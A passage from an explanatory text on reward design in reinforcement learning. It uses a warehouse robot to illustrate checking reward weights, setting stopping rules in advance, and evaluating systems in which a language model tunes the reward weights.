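From the first row to the second, the return rises while the most important signal gets worse. The same thing happened in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics run, where the combined reward rose as accuracy fell. Someone who looked only at the return would pick the robot from the second row. The designer should log slips and parcels as plain counts, before any weighting, clipping or normalisation, because returns calculated with different penalties aren't comparable.

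When the robot behaves oddly in the log, Knox and colleagues recommend editing the recorded trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour and comparing the two returns. Suppose that in a busy week there are 25 parcels in the dry aisles and the robot leaves five behind. Editing the trajectory so that the robot collects them lowers the return, because parcels beyond the limit of 20 earn nothing and collecting them uses more battery. The fault is therefore in the reward, and more training will not help. If the edited trajectory had the higher return, the problem would be that the robot had not learned well enough.

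Separate logs can't reveal harm that nobody measures. If the robot starts blocking a fire exit, every column may look fine.

### Vary the weights

A designer with time for several training runs should repeat them with the important weights halved and doubled. After halving the penalty to 300, the robot still avoids the narrow path when the risk is immediate. But when the 1 per cent risk comes 100 steps after the parcels, the risky option returns $1.5-1.10=0.40$, against 0.35 for the dry round. Reward C therefore passes in that warehouse at its original penalty but fails when the penalty is halved.

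If the behaviour hardly changes, the choice may be robust, or the weight may have little effect, as with the length rewards that Liu and colleagues tested. The separate logs help to distinguish these cases. The discount factor and the learning algorithm are also worth changing, given what Booth and colleagues found.

### Set the stopping rule in advance

Before training starts, the designer writes down when to stop a run and when to accept a saved policy. For example, once the penalty has reached 600, training stops if the robot slips more than five times in 300 shifts, and a saved policy passes only if it completes 300 test shifts without a slip. A policy that slips in 1 per cent of shifts has about a 5 per cent chance of passing.

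The chance of accepting a faulty policy is much higher if the designer tests many saved policies and keeps any that passes. With 20 policies that each slip in 1 per cent of shifts, at least one will pass about 63 per cent of the time. The designer should therefore choose one policy and test it again on new shifts. Even then, the result applies only to warehouses like those in the test.

### When a language model chooses the weights

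Some researchers now leave part of this work to language models. In *SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 writes a robot task as a program with several stages. A planner tests the program in simulation, and GPT-5.5 repairs it if necessary. The robot then learns from the planner's successful runs and improves through reinforcement learning, while GPT-5.5 adjusts the reward weights.

Within a stage, each requirement $j$ has a cost $c_j$ and a weight $w_j$, and the robot's progress score is

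$$S=1-\frac{\sum_j w_jc_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights means that the model can change only their relative sizes. The model can also change how far the robot may depart from the behaviour it learned from the planner, but it cannot change the accepted program. A separate test, fixed before the model writes the program, determines whether the robot has done the task. If the success rate during training falls below a set fraction of its earlier peak, training stops, and the model must choose new settings and try again.

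The system succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts, averaged over nine simulated tasks, compared with 36 per cent for a version with sparse rewards. None of the variants tested holds the weights constant and leaves everything else the same, so it is unclear how much the model's choices contributed.

Limits on the size of each reward term didn't prevent bad trade-offs. When robots trained on the program's reward without first learning from the planner, they never completed a task. Wang and colleagues observed that the robots often met the orientation requirements while moving away from their targets.

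They also tested Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model rewrites the whole reward in each round. Its best success rate over up to five training rounds averaged 18.2 per cent, but the average fell to 12.9 per cent in the final evaluation. They interpret the gap as a sign of overfitting, although picking the best of several noisy results would produce some gap even without overfitting.

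In the warehouse example, the separate test of success matters most. A robot that crosses the spill to deliver 15 parcels passes if success means delivering ten parcels, and the rule for stopping never applies. It fails every time if success means delivering five parcels without a crossing.

The designer can also check each set of weights by arithmetic before training with it. Suppose the language model raises the parcel reward in C from 0.1 to 0.5. Twenty parcels can then earn 10, and the penalty must be about 2,730 for the delayed 1 per cent risk to outweigh that reward. The penalty is still 600, so the designer can reject the proposal without training a robot.
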